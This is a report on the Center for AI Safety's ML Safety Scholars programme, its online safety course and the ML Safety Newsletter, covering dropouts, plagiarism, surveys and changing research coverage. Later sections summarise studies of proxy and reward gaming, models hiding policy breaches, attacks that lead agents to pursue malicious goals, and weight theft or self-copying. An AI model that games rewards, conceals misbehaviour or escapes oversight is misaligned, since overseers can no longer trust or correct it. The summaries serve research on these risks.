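CAIS told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week. It paid students who finished $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. Woodside kept the stipend close to what undergraduates often earn for summer research. He thought students who could already do research should mostly be doing that instead of taking the course, and a higher stipend might have tempted them away from research.

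Each teaching assistant held two office hours a week, 16 in all, at times that suited students in different parts of the world. One assistant a week also answered written questions. Students had to attend at least one of three weekly discussions. There weren't enough assistants to lead small groups, so the assistants put students into online breakout rooms and moved between them. Some students found that the others in their room had switched off their cameras, leaving them with nobody to talk to. Woodside decided to hold future discussions only if each had its own facilitator.

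The paper summaries worked better. According to the curriculum in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, students began in week 3 by summarising two well-known deep learning papers in at least 150 words each. From week 4 they also had to find a strength or weakness that the paper itself didn't mention. Hendrycks had suggested the exercise, and many students singled it out for praise. One wrote, "I felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher."

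The curriculum also had readings for the weekly discussions, starting with the larger questions about AI. In week 1 students watched a documentary, *We Need To Talk About A.I.*, and looked for a claim by one of its experts that had become much less true since 2020. CAIS added $4 to every stipend to pay for the film. In week 4 they read parts of *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on how AI could transform the world within decades, and in week 5 they read Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Students therefore met the main arguments before Hendrycks's first safety lecture, although he had left most of them to the end of his own course.

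In weeks 6 and 7, students read the sections of *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* that matched the lectures. For each research area, they had to pick out the strongest and weakest reasons for working on it, and the strongest and weakest criticisms. They also discussed whether monitoring would come too late to help, since a serious problem might already be a catastrophe by the time it appeared. The reading list gave MLSS students the kind of discussion that the engineer who reviewed the course had found missing from the lectures.

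Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the three CAIS had planned. Students could put off both lectures and assignments. Assignments for week 5, for example, were due on the Monday of week 7, so many students did not start week 5 until week 6. A university might set similar deadlines, but its students would still have to attend the lectures in week 5. The deep learning part of the course also went too fast. Woodside extended several deadlines for everyone and cancelled one assignment.

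Students had only two weeks for safety, but most worked long hours. In the exit survey, 78% of graduates reported working more than 20 hours a week, and 47% more than 30. At 25 hours a week, a student would have spent about 50 hours on safety, more than the 40 hours that CAIS later asked for in most of its eight-week programmes. The short schedule mainly left students less time to absorb the ideas and to catch up after a difficult assignment.

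### Dropouts

CAIS received more than 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside listed the reasons students gave for dropping out, and some gave more than one.

| Reason for leaving | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Work harder or longer than expected | 8 |
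| Had plagiarised | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or replied to staff | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by what staff had told them | 2 |
| Not specified | 6 |

Every applicant had ticked a box saying they were free 30 to 40 hours a week, but many later told Woodside they had thought the figure was exaggerated. He thought a blunter warning would have prevented much of the attrition. The table partly supports this, since at least 20 of the reasons concern time or difficulty. A warning would presumably have worked by discouraging these people from applying. That would have raised the completion rate and freed places for others, but it would not have helped a student with a part-time job finish the course.

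Students originally had to pass every assignment, and the pass mark was usually 70%. Woodside later let them miss two, because about six students would otherwise not have graduated in time. At first he officially gave extensions only for health and similar reasons, but in practice he nearly always agreed when somebody asked. The official rule therefore did the most harm to students who believed it, and he suspected that some of them dropped out without asking for an extension.

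Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Woodside estimated that women's odds of dropping out (the number who left divided by the number who stayed) were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% interval from 2.6 to 12.

Woodside did not give the underlying counts, but they can be roughly reconstructed. His percentages for women's reasons fit a group of 30 women. About 12 women graduated (19% of the 63 graduates), so about 18 left, and their odds of leaving were 18/12, or 1.5. Among everyone else, about 23 left and 51 graduated, for odds of about 0.45. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.3. Woodside's figure may be higher because his analysis included other factors, such as whether a student had already taken an ML course. The 95% interval that researchers usually report would also be wider than an 80% interval, running from about 1.7 to 18 here. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance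 alone, but its size is very uncertain.

Part of the difference came from personal, family or health reasons, which 20% of women and 9% of men gave for leaving. Another part was plagiarism, which was a reason for 17% of women and 5% of men. Each of these percentages represents only a handful of people. Woodside thought he should have offered extensions more actively and spent more time following up with students who were falling behind, especially women. Some of those who left suggested a slower track for people with other commitments.

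### Plagiarism

CAIS suspected 19 students of plagiarism, almost one in five of those it had admitted. Woodside was surprised, because he had expected better of people involved in effective altruism. He found no significant relationship between plagiarism and a background in the movement, but students who struggled with the assignments plagiarised more.

CAIS expelled at least two students who seemed to have enrolled intending to copy everything and collect the money. Others cheated less deliberately. Woodside had not written a clear policy at the start, and one student didn't seem to know the rules for programming assignments. Woodside thought that students usually cheat when they are close to a deadline, so he recommended "late days", a fixed number of days that students could use to submit work late without giving a reason.

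He accepted that the stipend had probably made plagiarism worse but still thought it worth paying. Most graduates told him that they would not have done MLSS without it, and only five said that money was their main motive. His judgement is reasonable for the graduates, but the survey left out students whom CAIS had expelled for copying, and they were the most likely to have come for the money.

### The exit survey

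All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey at the end. To get their final payment, they had to confirm by name, on a separate form, that they had completed the survey. 44 graduates said that MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. The graduates also liked the teaching, and 62% rated the deep learning part "very useful".

Every graduate had to answer, so the result does not depend on which graduates chose to reply. But the survey did not cover the 41 students who had dropped out. If none of them came to think safety more important, the share for the whole intake would be 44 out of 104, or 42%, instead of 70%. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Woodside acknowledged the bias towards graduates. He also asked dropouts for comments, which he found fairly similar to the overall feedback. Many of the dropouts wished the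 workload had been lighter.

Linking the survey to the stipend may also have affected the answers. The survey was anonymous, so nobody would lose money for a harsh answer, but students who have just worked for ten weeks and are about to be paid have some reason to feel the subject was worth their time. The readings may also have made the answers more favorable. Woodside thought he should have included more counterarguments, and said he would now add those of Katja Grace, a researcher who has written about weak points in the case for AI risk.

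The greatest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Measuring the programme's effect requires knowing how similar students would have changed over the same summer without it. CAIS had turned away more than 340 applicants and could have asked them the same question in June and again in August. Some of them probably read about AI safety that summer anyway. The comparison would have been imperfect, because CAIS had picked the students it thought strongest, but it would have given some idea of how much of the change to credit to MLSS.

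Woodside also tested whether students' answers on nine outcomes varied with gender, year of study or region, which makes 27 possible relationships. First- and second-year students were more likely to say that MLSS had made them think they were a good fit for the field, and students in the United States were less likely to say so. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 27 relationships would look significant by chance, so these patterns are weak evidence at best.

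His analysis of grades found that earlier ML courses, advanced mathematics and AGISF did not predict graduates' marks. This is weak evidence that beginners did as well as everyone else, because the analysis left out students who had dropped out. The graduates had also all passed nearly every assignment, sometimes at the second attempt, so their marks may not have varied enough to show a difference.

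Woodside planned to survey the students again in the spring, and he said the real test of the programme was what they went on to do.

### An audience that already knew the arguments

TW123 and colleagues designed Intro to ML Safety for ML researchers who might not be open to arguments about existential risk, but MLSS brought it to a very different audience. Of the 63 graduates, 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGISF or a similar reading group.

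By Woodside's account, few participants lacked a background in effective altruism. This follows from how CAIS advertised the programme, which he announced on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, through effective altruism's virtual programmes and through local groups. Word of mouth brought in some people who probably didn't read these sites often.

MLSS was looking for undergraduates who wanted to do empirical safety research, so it did not fail by its own standards. Such students can know the safety arguments well and still be unable to train a neural network. They can also know an argument without accepting it, and the 44 graduates who came to think safety more important evidently had not settled their views beforehand.

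MLSS could not show whether the ML-native framing works on sceptics. Nearly all the graduates said they had joined because they wanted to learn about ML safety specifically, and they had read Karnofsky and Carlsmith before they reached Hendrycks's lectures on robustness. A real test would have been to give the lectures to doctoral students in computer vision who had never heard of AGISF. CAIS also planned to use the feedback from MLSS to improve the course. These students could report bugs in the assignments, but they were poorly placed to say where a sceptical ML researcher would stop watching the lectures.

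The graduates were also younger than the researchers Hendrycks hoped to recruit. Half were in their first or second year of university in autumn 2022. They came from 14 countries, and about half were based in the United States. The largest groups were from the Georgia Institute of Technology (six) and Berkeley (five).

### The eight-week programmes

CAIS did not repeat MLSS. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 analysis based on models built for CAIS, describes MLSS as superseded by Intro to ML Safety and estimates that it was poor value compared with student groups or research stipends. From September 2022, CAIS offered the safety part of MLSS on its own as an eight-week online course, on terms that changed from one round to the next.

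| | MLSS, summer 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Spring 2023 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 30–40 | At least 5 | At least 5 | 5–10 |
| Stipend | $4,500 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| ML required | None | Deep learning | Deep learning | Solid deep learning |
| Weekly discussion | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |

The stipend fell much more than the hourly rate. An MLSS student who worked 35 hours a week for nine weeks earned about $14 an hour. A student who worked exactly five hours a week earned $25 an hour in autumn 2022 and $12.50 in spring 2023. The Center for AI Safety limited the autumn stipend to people eligible to work in the United States. Students elsewhere could take part without pay, whereas about half of the MLSS graduates had been based outside the country.

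The new format dealt with several of the summer's problems. Students could fit five hours a week around a degree or a job, which removed the main reason for the misunderstanding about time. They also no longer had to learn deep learning and safety in the same summer, so difficulty with deep learning could not reduce the time they had for safety. Woodside had recommended cutting the general ML part and giving deep learning more time, but CAIS dropped both parts and made knowledge of deep learning an entry requirement.

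This moved the difficulty to an earlier stage. The Center for AI Safety advised people without the background to work through six weeks of the MIT course and then 13 lectures of the Michigan course, or take part of one from New York University. MLSS students had covered much the same material in their first five weeks, but students now had to learn it without a stipend or teaching assistants. A second-year student who had never trained a network could join MLSS, but would have had a long period of unpaid study before the virtual programme. The change suited the course's original audience better, since ML researchers already know deep learning.

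The plans for discussions also improved. CAIS advertised for facilitators to run their own sections at about $30 an hour, as Woodside had wanted. Facilitators needed a strong background in deep learning, but in AI safety they only needed to have taken AGISF or something similar. CAIS warned that facilitators with only that much safety background might have to learn the material in advance each week, so some were probably only a few days ahead of their students on topics such as anomaly detection. In spring 2023, CAIS added optional weekly office hours.

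The autumn programme also had two tracks. The introductory track, for people new to AI safety, presented the debate about existential risk alongside the technical research. The advanced track was for people who already understood that debate and wanted to start contributing to empirical research. CAIS openly catered for both the audience Hendrycks had in mind and the one that MLSS had attracted. A 2023 reading list still offered some of this choice. In the safety engineering week, students could either read about how advanced AI might lead to a takeover or read a technical paper on fooling systems that answer questions about a text.

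The same reading list included sections of *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* in the weeks on robustness, monitoring and alignment, so these students also read criticisms of the methods they were learning. The list did not include Grace's counterarguments, which Woodside had wanted to add. The four coding assignments covered deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics, and students had to complete only two. This kept the workload down, but students could finish the programme having practised quite different things.

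It is harder to tell whether the other problems went away, because CAIS does not appear to have published figures on plagiarism in the virtual programmes or on whether women continued to drop out more often. Stipends still depended on completing the course, so students still had a reason to copy, though for less money.

### Enrolment and use at universities

In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that its two online cohorts in 2023 "collectively onboarded ~100 students, researchers, and industry engineers to AI safety", an average of about 50 per cohort. This is the only enrolment figure, and "onboarded" could mean that they enrolled or that they finished. If 100 people enrolled and dropped out at the same rate as in MLSS, about 60 would have completed the course, but the completion rate of a part-time programme could easily have been higher or lower. CAIS does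 not appear to have published a completion figure for any of the eight-week programmes, or any enrolment figure for autumn 2022.

The mention of researchers and engineers suggests that the 2023 cohorts were closer to the intended audience than the MLSS participants were. But CAIS gave no breakdown of participants and did not say how many had already encountered the arguments about AI risk. At least some recruitment still went through effective altruism channels.

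TW123 and colleagues had also hoped that universities would teach the course. At the time, the organisers of MLSS did not think any university devoted several weeks to AI safety. The announcement *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* mentioned possible in-person sections "at some universities", but these would have been local meetings of CAIS's own programme, and CAIS does not appear to have named a university where one took place. There is no published example of a university teaching the course for credit. One MLSS graduate was planning an ML safety reading group at their university, which would have been a more modest use of the material.

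Universities have since begun to teach the subject. Harvard (2025) offered a course that autumn with 13 in-person lectures on technical questions and the effects of AI on society. Like the virtual programmes, it required students to know ML already. The Harvard course shows that a university will now give a whole term to AI safety, but it is not evidence that the teachers took anything from Hendrycks's course.

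## What the newsletter covered and how it changed

Intro to ML Safety took a student about 40 hours. An issue of the ML Safety Newsletter takes a few minutes to read, and issue 19 is listed as a five-minute read on LessWrong, where Blair posts the newsletter. It could therefore reach people who would never sign up for a course, such as a doctoral student who already had a research topic. Hendrycks wrote in the first issue that the newsletter would cover "empirical safety research" and be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". The empirical focus excluded essays and thought experiments, and making the newsletter palatable presumably meant leaving out the talk of catastrophe that, in his experience, put ML researchers off.

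### The first issue

Hendrycks included 15 items of research in the first issue, along with a US National Science Foundation call for grant proposals. Some of the papers were new submissions to ICLR, one of the main ML conferences, so readers could see them before the conference accepted or rejected them. Three papers got a full summary, with a figure, a paragraph on the method and result, and a link. The other 12 items got one line each, such as "Certifying robustness to adversarial patches."

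The full summary on robustness was about Vision Transformers, image models built on the same architecture as language models. These models turn each part of a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers also had a second program describe the picture with tokens from a fixed set, a little like words from a dictionary, and gave the model both descriptions. They trained the model on ordinary photographs and tested it on cartoons, origami, paintings and toys, where adding the tokens raised its accuracy from 33.0% to 44.8%. Hendrycks added that it was unclear why this worked so well.

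Under the heading of monitoring, he summarised TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. A model with 6 billion parameters did 17% worse on it than one with 0.125 billion. The alignment paper was about proxy gaming. Researchers trained agents to direct simulated traffic, respond to a simulated epidemic, control blood sugar and play an Atari game, using rewards that only approximated the real aim. Larger networks were better at exploiting the gap between the reward and the aim. The researchers then tried to identify the agents that did this with anomaly detection.

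In both papers, the problem got worse as models grew. That made them good choices for the audience, since an ML researcher who expects larger models to fix most faults has little reason to work on safety. The papers also fit the definition in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which had singled out cases where more capable systems can be expected to be less safe.

The issue doesn't mention existential risk. In the same month, Hendrycks explained in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter how each of his research problems related to it. He evidently wrote differently for the two audiences.

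### Criticism and self-interest

Shah had said he found safety papers hard to put in context, and the early issues helped readers somewhat with this. In issue 3, Hendrycks summarised a method that trains an anomaly detector on artificial outliers. It generates these outliers as points in the model's internal representation, away from where the training examples cluster, instead of as whole pictures. Hendrycks thought the method worked well, but he pointed out that the researchers had not tried the harder test, in which the anomalies are new categories from a similar source, so nobody could tell whether the detector recognised anything but very unusual inputs.

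The Center for AI Safety kept up this habit in issue 8. One paper reported that a language model could write political statements that a divided group would agree on, and that people rated these above human-written ones. The center noted in its summary that the paper didn't appear to consider the simple explanation that the model's statements were more watered down.

Hendrycks chose papers from a field in which he was an active researcher, and some of them concerned his own work. The first summary in issue 3 compared Vision Transformers with convolutional networks, an older kind of image model. The transformers withstood attacks better only because they used the GELU, an activation function that Hendrycks had helped invent, and convolutional networks did about as well when they used it too. In issue 9, the Center for AI Safety gave a full summary to MACHIAVELLI, a set of games from Hendrycks's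 team, and referred to the team only as "the authors". The newsletter is therefore not a neutral sample of safety research, though this doesn't mean that the papers were poor choices.

### From photographs to language models

The table counts research entries by area in five issues of the newsletter. An entry with links to several papers counts once, and the table excludes news about jobs, grants and courses.

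| | Issue 1 | Issue 3 | Issue 8 | Issue 16 | Issue 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All research items | 15 | 19 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Full summaries | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Full summaries about language models | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The counts for issues 1 and 3 follow Hendrycks's headings. The counts for the other issues follow the definitions on the ML Safety website, which uses the course's broad sense of alignment and puts honesty under it. Some items could go in a different category. For example, training a model to confess its misbehaviour is work on honesty, but an operator would use the confessions for monitoring. Hendrycks himself put TruthfulQA under monitoring in issue 1.

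Four of the six full summaries in issue 3 of the ML Safety Newsletter were about image models, and the other two were about agents that learn from rewards. Language models appeared only in one-line items, mostly on attacks. The balance had begun to shift by issue 4, where Hendrycks covered a study in which GPT-3 stated in words how confident it was, and another in which models that explained their reasoning before answering were harder to fool. By issue 8, more than half of the full summaries were about language models. Issues 16 and 19 had nothing on image classifiers.

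Of the newsletter's topics, anomaly detection lost the most coverage. In issue 3, Hendrycks described a flaw in how researchers tested it. Earlier papers had claimed that transformers were better than convolutional networks at spotting anomalies, but the models had seen similar pictures in their early training. When researchers tested them on over 700,000 images of more than 1,000 species missing from the usual training collections, the transformers had no marked advantage.

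In issue 4 he described a new method, virtual logit matching, which beat the maximum softmax baseline on most tests without any retraining. Its score is roughly

anomaly score = virtual logit − largest ordinary logit

The virtual logit measures how much of the input's internal representation lies outside the directions that matter most for the training examples, so a high value is evidence that the input is unfamiliar. A high value for the largest ordinary logit is evidence that the input belongs to a known class. The score is the virtual logit minus the largest ordinary logit. A photograph of a cat with a virtual logit of 1 and a largest ordinary logit of 4 scores −3. A picture of a toaster with a virtual logit of 3 and a largest ordinary logit of 1.2 scores 1.8 and is flagged as unfamiliar.

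Issue 8 then covered a theoretical result on the same baseline. The highest softmax probability is provably the best guide to whether a classifier is about to make a mistake, but not to whether an input comes from outside the training data. A reader who followed these issues would have known the state of the art on a problem from Hendrycks's course. Issues 16 and 19 don't cover the topic, probably because people type almost anything into a chatbot, so it is hard to say which inputs count as anomalies.

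The newsletter kept covering robustness, but the failures it described changed. In issue 1, a model might mistake a painting of a dog for something else. Issue 16 covered a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. To build it, Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute collected 1.8 million attempts to make agents pursue 44 malicious goals, all from a public competition, and kept the 4,700 attacks that worked most broadly. With one attempt per goal, the attacks produced between 20% and 70% of the harmful behaviours. With ten, most models carried out nearly all of the harmful requests. Larger models were hardly any safer, and Hendrycks had picked the same kind of result for the first issue.

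Systemic safety took up a larger share of the newsletter's later, shorter issues. Two of the four items in issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter were about computer security. In one study, an AI agent searched a large university's network for weaknesses and outscored nine of the ten professionals doing the same job, at a cost of $59 an hour. In the other, researchers from CAIS and two universities found that thieves could get a large model's weights out of a guarded data centre more easily than earlier analyses suggested. Four and a half years earlier, the systemic safety section had been two lines at the end of issue 1, one on security holes in code written by GitHub Copilot and one on a system for making better decisions.

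The source of the research also changed. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 for one study in issue 19, and researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used real conversations with Claude for another. A student outside those companies can learn from such work but can't easily repeat it, whereas any laboratory with a few good graphics cards could run the ImageNet tests in issues 1 and 3. But the team behind the agent that searched the university's network released it for others to use, and some of the work in issue 16 on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data used models of only 6.9 billion parameters. Still, someone looking for a first research project would find fewer candidates in the newsletter now.

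### Proxy gaming from issue 1 to issue 19

The newsletter continued to cover proxy gaming as its focus moved to language models. Issue 1 described agents that exploited rewards in simulators. Issue 4 covered model-based optimisation, which is used to design objects with certain properties when real tests are expensive. Researchers train a proxy to predict the test results, and a program searches for the design with the highest predicted score. The search tends to find designs that the proxy overrates. One remedy in the paper featured in the issue was to make the proxy smooth, so that similar designs get similar scores and the search has fewer isolated peaks to find.

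In issue 8 the proxy was a model that scores a language model's answers. Measuring gaming requires the true score, which is expensive to get from human judges. The researchers therefore used one model in place of the humans, trained a set of proxies to imitate it, and trained language models to score well on the proxies. They could then compare the two scores at every stage. With enough training, the language models' proxy scores kept rising while their scores from the model standing in for the humans fell. The same happened without any further training when a program generated many answers and picked the one that the proxy scored highest.

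By issue 19, the evidence came from people using a commercial product. Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that might undermine the user's agency or distort their view of reality or of their own values. Signs of this were becoming more common in conversations that users had rated, and users sometimes rated such conversations highly. A model trained on such ratings often rewarded these conversations too, so a company that trained its chatbot to score well with that model could unintentionally increase this behaviour.

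Woodside and Hendrycks had argued in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that simple problems can stand in for harder ones, and this history gives that view some support. A failure seen in the simulators of 2021 later appeared in language models. These issues contain less evidence that work on anomaly detection in photographs carried over in the same way. But the newsletter's writers changed along with the technology, so a topic may have dropped out because the new writer found it less interesting.

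### Explaining why the research matters

The early issues were written for specialists. To follow the item on softmax probabilities in issue 8, readers already had to know the two tasks it compared and why anyone would compare them. A software engineer could follow most of issues 16 and 19, which open each item with a one-sentence summary, describe the experiment in several paragraphs and end with a passage headed "Why This Matters".

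The longer format leaves room to explain an experiment properly. In the GPT-5 study, the researchers trained the model on ordinary tasks, but a quarter of the time they also had it report any breaches of OpenAI's safety policy after finishing the task. A second language model judged the report. GPT-5's reward depended only on whether the report was accurate, so reporting a breach did not lower the reward. In tests meant to provoke invented facts or cheating, the trained model was much more likely than the ordinary version to report its misbehaviour.

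The summary also included a warning that if a developer used the confessions to train away the bad behaviour, training would favour models that behave well but also models that misbehave and hide it. To avoid this, the researchers used separate examples for the two kinds of training. They attributed GPT-5's unreported breaches to confusion rather than concealment.

The newsletter introduced existential risk gradually. Issue 9, in 2023, included a paper arguing that natural selection may favour AI systems over humans, because companies under competitive pressure will keep the systems that are best at spreading, and those may be selfish. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the issue that the newsletter normally covered empirical papers, but that the field also needed "conceptual and ethical insights". It also replaced "palatable" with "accessible" in the newsletter's statement of purpose. The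 change may have been only stylistic, but it suits a newsletter that no longer has to avoid discussing existential risk.

Issue 9 also moved toward policy. One paper proposed a way for a government to check that a company had trained a large model according to the rules. The chips in a data centre would periodically record their memory, and the company would then prove, without handing over its data, that only permitted methods could have produced those records. CAIS pointed out that nobody had yet agreed what a safe training run was, so there were no standards to check against.

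Issues 16 and 19 don't use the term "existential risk", but they take for granted much that Hendrycks left out of the first issue. Issue 19 discusses an AI system that might copy its own weights out of a data centre, and people who hand over more and more decisions to AI. These topics might well have made an ML researcher stop reading in 2021. By 2026 large companies and universities were publishing papers on them, so the writers needed less tact.

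The later issues were less strict about capabilities externalities. Issue 16 opened with Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests how well language models forecast world events. It uses live questions from a prediction market, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and it measures both calibration and the profit a model would make by betting. Most models beat the average human forecaster on the market, but none matched the best. The passage on why this matters says AI could transform forecasting and help people avert disasters. It does not mention that better prediction makes a system more capable in general, although Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed "general prediction" as a capability. Issue 19 included a more careful discussion of an agent that searched for security holes. Both defenders and attackers can use such a tool, but the summary argued that attackers may gain more because critical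 infrastructure often runs on old software that is hard to repair without interrupting service.

### Who wrote it, and how often

Hendrycks promised a monthly newsletter in issue 1, but by issue 3 he had dropped the word "monthly" from the same sentence. The newsletter passed from Hendrycks to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and then to Blair, and sources outside it name different authors. Reletter's directory entry, *ML Safety Newsletter*, lists both Hendrycks and Blair, while a list of recommendations from CAIS gives only Hendrycks.

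Nineteen issues came out between October 2021 and 12 March 2026, an average of about one every three months.

The newsletter's pace varied. Issue 10 came out in 2023, judging by its place among Dan H's forum posts, so the first ten issues were less than three months apart on average. Issue 14 came out in about the first half of 2025, according to rough dates from Reletter, so the pace between those two issues was only two or three a year. Blair's issues came faster. Issue 17 came out on 19 November 2025, issue 18 came 62 days later, and issue 19 came 51 days after that.

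The newsletter seems to have paused after issue 19. In early June 2026, Blair's LessWrong page listed no later issue, and issue 20 does not appear to have come out since. If none had come out by late November, the gap had lasted more than eight months. Reletter's directory is not good evidence on this, because it still listed issue 18 as the latest about two months after issue 19 came out. Blair is among the named writers of two issues of CAIS's other newsletter from summer 2026.

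### Other newsletters

ML researchers who wanted to follow AI safety had other choices, including Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which had come out far more regularly than Hendrycks's ever would. It was for people already working on alignment or thinking about it, and Shah covered conceptual work as well as experiments.

Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons, launched weekly ML Safety Updates in 2022. Each was a video of four to six minutes, and from October they also came out as a podcast and a written newsletter. The organisers thought existing digests were either biased towards particular topics or out of date. Despite the similar name, their selection was quite different from that of Hendrycks. The update of 20 October began with Katja Grace's arguments that AI might not be an existential risk. She argued, for instance, that capable systems need not pursue goals single-mindedly,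 and that a system might learn human values from data much as an image model learns that faces have noses. The update then covered a reply to Grace and an essay predicting artificial general intelligence within 20 years. It thus presented both sides of the kind of argument that Hendrycks had kept out of his first issue. By spring 2023 Apart Research's newsletter had reached issue 27, more issues than the ML Safety Newsletter had published by 2026.

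In issue 9, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced its own *AI Safety Newsletter*, which it described as more frequent, broader in subject and meant for a wider audience. CAIS has called it weekly, but the twelve issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026 came out every two weeks on average. It covers elections, lawsuits, treaties and company news, and openly discusses existential risk. CAIS also takes part in the disputes that the newsletter covers. *AISN #86* led with Anthropic's stock market launch and a public statement, organised by CAIS, criticising the company.

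| Newsletter | Intended readers | Selection | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Newsletter | ML researchers | Empirical papers, with some conceptual ones later | About every three months on average |
| Alignment Newsletter | People interested in alignment | Conceptual and empirical work, jobs and grants | More than 160 issues by October 2021 |
| ML Safety Updates | People in or entering AI safety | Papers, forum arguments and opportunities | Weekly at launch |
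| AI Safety Newsletter | General public | News, policy and some research | About every two weeks in 2026 |

The *AI Safety Newsletter* has also covered some technical news. In early August 2026 it covered the escape of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in early September it covered two technical reports on the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These stories would have suited the ML Safety Newsletter well, but it didn't cover them if it published no issue after March.

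Hendrycks had also tried to fill the time between issues with a Reddit forum, which he announced in issue 4 of the ML Safety Newsletter. New safety papers would be added to it several times a week, including many that he had no room for in the newsletter. A Twitter account repeated the posts. The newsletter could remain selective because researchers who wanted fuller coverage could follow the forum or the account.

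### Subscribers

The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported "over 7,500 subscribers" across its two newsletters in its review of the year. It did not say how many people subscribed to each, or whether it counted someone who subscribed to both as two subscribers. The split is hard to guess from the total because the technical newsletter was older, but the other came out much more often and was for a wider public.

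There is no published readership figure for the ML Safety Newsletter alone, and Reletter shows its estimate only to paying customers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed "Over 23,000 subscribers" in May 2026 on the front page of the *AI Safety Newsletter*, its separate newsletter for the general public. That figure shows that CAIS's public audience grew a great deal after 2023, but not how many ML researchers read the technical ML Safety Newsletter.

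On LessWrong, issues 17 to 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter received 5, 14 and 6 points from readers' votes. Four issues of the *AI Safety Newsletter* from about the same months, also listed on Blair's page, received between 5 and 10 points, while Blair's own post about the model Gemini 3 received 178. Neither newsletter attracted much attention there, although people can read an issue by email and never vote on it. LessWrong's readers are also mostly people who already follow AI safety, and Hendrycks had started the ML Safety Newsletter to reach researchers who did not.

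## What is known about reach and careers

CAIS published a few figures on the use of Intro to ML Safety. Nobody appears to have counted the former students who now work in safety, or followed a comparison group to see how many would have done so without the course. CAIS modelled the value of its student programmes in 2023, but that model is not a record of students' later careers.

### How many people used the course

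The largest published figure for the course's reach comes from outside CAIS. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming for free, announced in *Building Safe AI* that it had put the whole lecture course on its YouTube channel, which has 10.8 million subscribers. A third-party tracking site's entry for Hendrycks's *AI Safety* lists 31,616 views of the video. The count is undated, so the current number may well be higher.

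The number of views is a weak measure of how much people studied. The video lasts more than eight and a half hours, and somebody who left after a few minutes may count as much as somebody who watched to the end. The overview of existential risk starts just before the seven-hour mark. That lecture and the next one, on possible hazards, together take less than 15 minutes, so a viewer who skipped around could easily have missed them.

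Still, freeCodeCamp's viewers were probably closer than most of CAIS's students to the audience TW123 and colleagues designed the course for. They were programmers with no particular connection to effective altruism, although the site recommended a solid background in ML and deep learning. But freeCodeCamp dropped the ML-native framing and told readers that the technical topics were meant to "mitigate existential risks", so a sceptic would have seen that idea before watching the course.

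CAIS does not appear to have published view counts for its recordings or figures on how many people used the repository of assignments. A few figures exist for its taught programmes, and they measure different things.

| Count | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Students admitted to ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) | Just over 100 | Summer 2022 |
| MLSS graduates | 63 | Summer 2022 |
| People "onboarded" in two virtual programmes | About 100 | 2023 |
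| Participants in the course that followed Intro to ML Safety | 240 | 2024 |

CAIS therefore admitted or "onboarded" a little over 200 people to Intro to ML Safety, plus an unknown number in autumn 2022. The 240 participants in 2024 took a different course, for a different audience.

The figure for 2023 comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the year that covers other projects in more detail. For example, CAIS gave researchers free computing power and reported about 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers. When it asked users what they would have done without this help, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scope. People who get free computing have a reason to overstate its value, but CAIS did at least ask about the counterfactual effect. The review has no such figure for the course.

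CAIS also helped organise social events on ML safety at two leading conferences in 2023, and roughly 300 researchers came to each. These were the people Hendrycks had wanted to reach, and they outnumbered the participants in that year's virtual programmes several times over, though a conversation at a conference is a much smaller commitment than 40 hours of study.

### What former students said

CAIS does not appear to have published results from the follow-up survey of MLSS students that Woodside planned for spring 2023. The remaining evidence is what graduates said as they finished MLSS.

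Woodside concluded from the exit survey that many graduates were trying to work in AI safety and that MLSS had made them more confident in this choice. In one analysis, he counted students as heading for a career in ML safety if they were already taking steps towards one or saw at least a 90% chance of doing so within a year. This definition is strict, but students can still change their plans once they start applying for jobs.

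MLSS also made some students less keen to do safety research. Woodside did not think this was necessarily bad, because many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. These students would count as failures if the program were judged by how many went into safety careers, although it is better for them to learn that they dislike the work after ten weeks than after a doctorate.

Some graduates described larger effects. One wrote, "This program has definitely altered the course of my career." Another thought that MLSS had advanced their knowledge of AI safety by at least a year. A third was still "fairly unsure" about being a good fit for technical research, and a fourth felt encouraged to pursue "a future in AI", which may not mean AI safety. Woodside chose the comments that stood out to him, and the students were anonymous, so nobody can check what they did next.

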